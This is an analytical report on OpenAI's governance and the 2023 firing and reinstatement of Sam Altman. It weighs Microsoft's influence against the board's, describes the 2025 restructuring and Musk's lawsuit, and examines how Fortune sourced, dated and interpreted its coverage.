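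But Confino also called Microsoft's ability to withhold computing power an "even bigger trump card" than the pressure other investors could apply. Brenner similarly said that investors had no formal say but "have a lot to say because they provide the capital". The articles disagree much less than their headlines suggest. Kahn began with Microsoft's power and Confino with the board's, but both acknowledged that the other party had power too.

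The board and Microsoft both had real power, but of different kinds. The board used its formal authority to dismiss Altman, and no investor could overrule that decision. Microsoft and the employees could make the decision ruinous by leaving OpenAI without computers or staff.

In text messages on 21 November 2023, Altman, who was negotiating his return, asked Microsoft's executives about possible new directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors, GeekWire reported. Neither got a seat. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought that appointing the economist Larry Summers was too risky, but Summers joined the board anyway. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Microsoft had a lot of influence for a company with no formal role in choosing directors,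 but it did not have the control Kahn described.

Confino, by contrast, overstated the board's independence by writing that it "answers to no one". OpenAI was a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's later restructuring, and California obtained concessions before agreeing not to oppose the plan in court (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*).

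### In defence of the structure

OpenAI's structure allowed its directors to act against investors' financial interests. Platformer explained that the founders had chosen a nonprofit because they did not want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence, and that the board's job was to put safe AI ahead of money. The directors dismissed a popular chief executive while investors were negotiating to value the company at $86 billion, and they did not ask any of those investors first. Directors with a duty to shareholders would have found this very hard to do.

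On this view, the directors were at fault, rather than the structure, because they never properly explained their decision. Platformer argued that they had overestimated their power, but that the same arrangement might have worked with a chief executive who had fewer outside ventures.

The board had another weakness, unrelated to Microsoft's money, that neither Kahn nor Confino discussed. It depended on OpenAI's managers to tell it what was going on, so it could hardly restrain a product it hadn't heard of. According to GeekWire, Toner and McCauley testified that they found out about ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. The Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley also described growing doubts about whether the board had meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm.

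Kahn also left out one of the board's best sources of leverage. TechRepublic notes that the board could decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to Nolan, declaring AGI might have ended or changed Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early, which suggests that it took the threat somewhat seriously.

### What replaced it

On 28 October 2025, the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, "remains in control" and holds shares worth about $130 billion. Microsoft's stake is roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025).

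According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, employees and other investors own around 47% of the new corporation, and no one's returns are capped any longer. All the foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board except Zico Kolter, who heads the safety committee. The foundation can overrule the corporation, but mostly the same people would be making both decisions.

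Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company's approval rights covered the conversion, even though it had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board, GeekWire reported. Microsoft's talks with OpenAI took nearly a year and were the main obstacle to the restructuring, according to Nolan. Microsoft secured access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reach AGI. An independent panel must now verify any claim to have reached AGI. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

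Musk asked the court to undo the conversion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had filed his lawsuit too late, and the judge agreed, AP reported. The claims against Microsoft failed for the same reason, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The jury did not rule on the merits, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, so OpenAI's victory does not settle whether Microsoft had too much control. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

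Kahn had written that if the board brought Altman back and resigned, that would prove OpenAI's structure had failed to keep a big company from controlling it. That claim was too strong, because the nonprofit still has legal control and OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft. In March 2026, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round that included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Tom's Hardware.

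But Kahn was right that OpenAI's need for money would weaken its restrictions on investors. Microsoft and other investors applied pressure. Nolan reported that SoftBank, the venture firm Thrive and others had made some of their promised funding conditional on the restructuring. OpenAI had to give up the caps to collect all of it.

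## How did Fortune cover Sam Altman's firing and return?

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and he had his job back by early the following Wednesday. In those five days Fortune ran more than forty stories about the crisis. Its staff wrote nearly all of them, but much of the news in them came from other newsrooms or from public posts on X (formerly Twitter).

### From 17 to 29 November

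On the Friday of the firing, Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, quoted the board's statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman quit hours later. Microsoft would not comment on the board's claim about Altman. Robison cited other journalists for possible reasons behind the firing. Eric Newcomer wrote in his newsletter that everyone wanted to know how much money OpenAI was burning. Semafor reported that Altman had been raising a separate investment fund, and the technology journalist Kara Swisher had heard of a "misalignment" between the company's profit and nonprofit camps.

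Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back. Late on Sunday the board instead chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Fortune's account, *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023), credited the news to The Information. Minutes earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Murati was trying to rehire Altman.

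At 3:46 on Monday morning, Robison reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. She relied on posts by Nadella and Altman. That day, OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed their decision. By evening, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, also signed.

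The crisis ended in the early hours of Wednesday 22 November. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Gordon, like Robison on Monday, worked from statements on X.

A week later, OpenAI promised an independent review of what had happened and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board. The staff still had no explanation, and a senior employee told Semafor on 29 November, "We are still in the dark about a lot of things."

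### Why the dates need care

Fortune rewrote its stories as events moved on and left the original date at the top. The clearest case is *Sam Altman has been reinstated as OpenAI CEO* (Mollman, 2023), which is dated 4:42 p.m. on 19 November, more than two days before OpenAI announced his return. The web address belongs to an earlier version, and Fortune updated the story on 22 November, according to a note at the end. The update missed a sentence that still places Sutskever "on the current board", even though the next paragraph introduces the board that replaced him.

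Other pages have no such note. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (2023), a running summary by Fortune's technology editor, Alexei Oreskovic, is dated Saturday but opens with Sunday's events and links to Kahn's article about Microsoft's power, which Fortune published on Sunday. Robison's report of the firing is timestamped 3:40 p.m. but includes Brockman's resignation. In her story about Shear, the photo caption says that Murati "is planning to rehire" Altman, but the article says that the plan had collapsed. A story by Paige Hagy in Fortune's archive is dated 21 November, but its headline mentions Altman's "dramatic return", which OpenAI didn't announce until after midnight in New York.

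Fortune's timestamps are in Eastern time, three hours ahead of OpenAI's office in San Francisco, so two Fortune writers correctly put Nadella's announcement on different days, one on Sunday night and the other on Monday morning.

As a result, the archive shows what Fortune eventually published about each day, but it is poor evidence of what readers knew at a particular hour or which outlet reported a fact first.

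### Where the facts came from

Oreskovic's summary is the easiest place to measure how much Fortune depended on others, because he named his sources for most of the developments in it. It covers eleven, counting his two paragraphs about the same staff memo as one.

| Development | Source Oreskovic gave |
|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman meet executives at OpenAI's office, and the executives press for their return | Bloomberg and The Information |
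| Murati and other executives want the board to resign | Bloomberg |
| Taylor and someone from Microsoft are due to join a new board | None |
| Strategy chief Jason Kwon tells staff OpenAI is "optimistic" that Altman will return | The Information |
| Altman posts that he loves the OpenAI team | Altman's post on X |
| The board agrees in principle to resign, then wavers | The Verge |
| Investors plan to put pressure on the board | Forbes |
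| Altman and Brockman pitch a new company to investors | New York Times |
| Operating chief Brad Lightcap tells staff the firing was not over "malfeasance" | Axios |
| The board fires Altman | The board's statement |
| The news appears to catch Microsoft off guard, and Brockman and others resign | None |

Seven of the eleven items came from other outlets. Bloomberg and The Information each supplied two, including one credited to both, and The Verge, Forbes, Axios and the New York Times supplied one each. Oreskovic credited nothing to Fortune's own reporting. He gave no source for the item about Taylor, but it probably came from Bloomberg too, because another Fortune (2023) story that Sunday, also by Steve Mollman, mentioned Taylor while relaying what people familiar with the matter had told "Bloomberg and others".

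This count makes Fortune look more dependent on other people's news than it was overall, because collecting such news is the purpose of a running summary. Judging by bylines alone, Fortune looks much more self-reliant. Its archive page for the first weekend lists fifteen stories, only three of them syndicated, two from Bloomberg and one from the Associated Press. Mollman wrote seven of the twelve staff stories, but several of his headlines present the story as a summary of what somebody had already said, such as Musk's past remarks about Sutskever or Altman's comments at a summit the day before his firing.

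Bloomberg's reporting reached Fortune's readers in two forms. Chang, Ludlow and colleagues' *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (2023) was a syndicated Bloomberg story, while Oreskovic and Robison retold Bloomberg's findings under their own names. Both forms properly credited Bloomberg, but when they reported the same fact, they were not independent confirmations of it.

In *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (2023), published on Monday morning, Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, wrote that she understood "one of the VC firms helped draft" the staff petition. OpenAI's venture capital (VC) investors stood to lose their money if Altman stayed away. The claim, Fortune's most striking addition to the story, matters because the letter looked like a spontaneous revolt and was one of the main reasons the board gave way. Shontell did not name the firm or describe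 her source, and the other coverage from that week cited here doesn't confirm the claim. Even if she was right, the employees had their own reasons to sign, including a share sale that depended on Altman.

Jessica Mathews had firmer evidence in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (2023). Two people with direct knowledge told her on Monday that some firms were still exploring a lawsuit against the directors. She credited Forbes with reporting the idea over the weekend, and added that Microsoft's offer to Altman had not made the firms drop it and that one source expected several firms to contribute. Mathews pointed out that the investors had few other options because their holdings gave them no control.

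Reuters had much the same story from its own sources, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI investors consider suing board after Altman's ouster*, so Mathews's report was useful confirmation but not an exclusive. The next day, Luisa Beltran repeated the findings in a Fortune newsletter and said she didn't blame the investors.

Fortune also covered corporate governance well. For *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (2023), Lila MacLellan interviewed two specialists in recruiting and advising directors. They objected that the new board was too small, all male, and short of expertise in AI, law and cybersecurity. In March 2024 OpenAI added three women to the board, including a former general counsel of Sony, which addressed several of these objections.

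### How the forecasts turned out

Shontell's headline forecast was correct. At 11:39 on Monday morning, when Altman was apparently on his way to Microsoft, she argued that too many people stood to lose money for the matter to end there. About 38 hours later, Gordon reported Altman's return, which Shontell had said could take "weeks or months". She also picked D'Angelo as the director most likely to change sides after Sutskever, and he was the one who stayed on.

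Shontell's judgement looks even better beside Semafor's *How Satya Nadella won* (2023), published two hours later. It said that OpenAI had "nowhere to go" and would face a huge exodus almost immediately, and that Microsoft had most likely just acquired an $80 billion company for basically nothing. Semafor gave more detail than Shontell on Microsoft's contractual advantages, but it treated Nadella's offer as the end of the dispute, whereas she asked who still had a reason to fight.

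Shontell's other forecast is harder to judge. She wrote that a tender offer valuing OpenAI at $86 billion was "as good as dead without Altman back". That afternoon Mathews wrote that the deal would likely fall apart without him, "as Fortune reported on Monday", which made an editor's prediction sound like a fact. Altman returned, so her prediction was never tested. Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, reported for The Information that the sale was on track again and should close in December. It did not close until February 2024, at the same price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). The delay suggests that Shontell was right about how much the deal depended on Altman, but it doesn't show that the deal would have died without him.

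Two days after the return, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) warned of a brain drain that might "derail" the company. Hetzner's main source was Jason Schloetzer, a Georgetown University academic who thought employees would have to choose between commerce and the original mission. In an early sign of a brain drain, Semafor reported on 29 November that OpenAI's rival Cohere had received several inquiries from OpenAI staff. Sutskever left in 2024 to found his own AI company, and Murati has also left. But OpenAI was worth $852 billion by May 2026, so the departures did not derail it.

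### What Fortune thought the dispute was about

Fortune's writers repeatedly admitted that they did not know why the board had acted, but they also speculated about its reasons. On Saturday, *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) described a "leading theory" that the nonprofit's mission had conflicted with commercial ambition. The article connected this conflict to a wider quarrel between "accelerationists", who want faster AI development, and "doomers", who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Its evidence came from Bloomberg, Swisher and Kevin Roose of the New York Times.

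On Monday Jeff John Roberts went further in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (2023). Effective altruism is a movement for doing the most good with the resources available, and some of its supporters regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Roberts noted that Toner and McCauley had ties to it. He compared OpenAI with FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had professed the same beliefs. He also repeated The Atlantic's description of Sutskever burning a wooden effigy of an AI with harmful goals. Roberts conceded that it was "hard to know for sure" how much the movement had contributed, but his headline included no such caveat, and nothing in the piece connects anyone's beliefs to the vote.

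Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's meltdown*, was more careful at first, calling the cause "still unclear, even to tech insiders". He offered two possibilities, Altman's outside business ventures and a disagreement about safety. A few paragraphs later, however, he stated as fact, without giving a source, that the firing came after Sutskever and his allies had worried for a year about the rush to sell products.

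Other outlets made similar guesses. Semafor wrote that "the whole point" of the dismissal was that Altman was commercialising the technology too quickly. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), by the former Fortune writer Mathew Ingram, compared several explanations at the end of the month. Reuters had linked the firing to Q*, a research advance that some staff thought significant, but several sources later doubted the connection. In The Atlantic, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote that ChatGPT's success had widened existing rifts inside the company.

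The most specific account, in The New York Times, described a personal conflict. Altman reportedly confronted Toner over an academic paper he considered too critical of OpenAI and too kind to its rival Anthropic, then tried to remove her from the board. Toner and Sutskever reportedly treated this as evidence against him.

Fortune had already published a good reason to doubt that safety was the direct cause. According to Oreskovic's summary of his memo, Lightcap said the firing had nothing to do with the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and blamed a breakdown in communication. The board's decision had surprised Lightcap, an executive, so he may not have known everything, but his denial was more direct evidence than what the directors read or who their friends were.

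### What later evidence showed

The board's own explanation, which Robison had quoted on the first day, has held up best. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, said the old board's statement had accurately described its reasons. It attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The summary also criticised the directors for acting in haste and giving Altman no chance to respond.

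Fortune's report on the review, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024), correctly pointed out that the summary never explained where the loss of trust came from. But Gerut wrongly wrote that WilmerHale had found the board "should not have fired Altman". The firm found only that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had acted within their discretion, which leaves open whether they chose well. She also wrote that Brockman would rejoin the board, but OpenAI announced only Altman's return, not Brockman's. And she concluded prematurely that the review had put to rest any suspicion that Altman was up to something "nefarious".

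Toner gave some of the missing explanation on a podcast later in 2024. She said executives had given the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations", according to a Verge story reposted by Techyes. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published a book about OpenAI that drew on insiders' accounts. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt, describes how the board came to distrust Altman but could not persuade his staff. Among other episodes, it recounts what Altman told the directors in winter 2022 about a joint safety board.

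Sutskever's evidence is the most detailed. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, one or all of those directors had asked him to collect supporting screenshots. The Marketing AI Institute reported that he kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

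At the 2026 trial, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Confino was therefore right about the year of tension, but Sutskever's memo was more about honesty than the speed of product launches.

In similar testimony, Murati accused Altman of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever said he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". In November 2023, Fortune had presented her mainly as the interim chief executive who was trying to bring Altman back.

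Fortune carried a syndicated Associated Press story on part of the trial, Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026). In it, Toner describes "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight, and says there was "no one single cause".

These witnesses were not neutral, since all of them had taken part in the events and Sutskever now runs another AI company. Toner has also publicly disputed Sutskever's memory of a proposal that weekend to merge OpenAI with Anthropic. But Sutskever wrote his memo in 2023, before Musk's lawsuit, and he still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI when he testified, so he had little financial reason to damage it.

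Distrust of Altman and conflict with the board are by far the best-supported explanations. The effective altruism theory has gained very little support. Safety probably mattered indirectly, since directors can't supervise it if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. Sutskever also testified that Altman's conduct did not help create safe AGI. Confino's other suggestion, about outside ventures, remains possible. WilmerHale did not list them among the causes it ruled out, and OpenAI tightened its conflict-of-interest policy when it published the findings.

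Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he blamed the dispute partly on "misunderstandings". The jury decided the case on timing, so it made no finding about his honesty. Altman also doubted that candour was "the full reason" for his dismissal, noting that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning", the Daily Journal reported. His account fits The Verge's report that the board agreed in principle that Saturday to restore him. But by then the directors faced a deadline to prevent mass resignations, so they could have wanted him back without trusting him any more than when they fired him.
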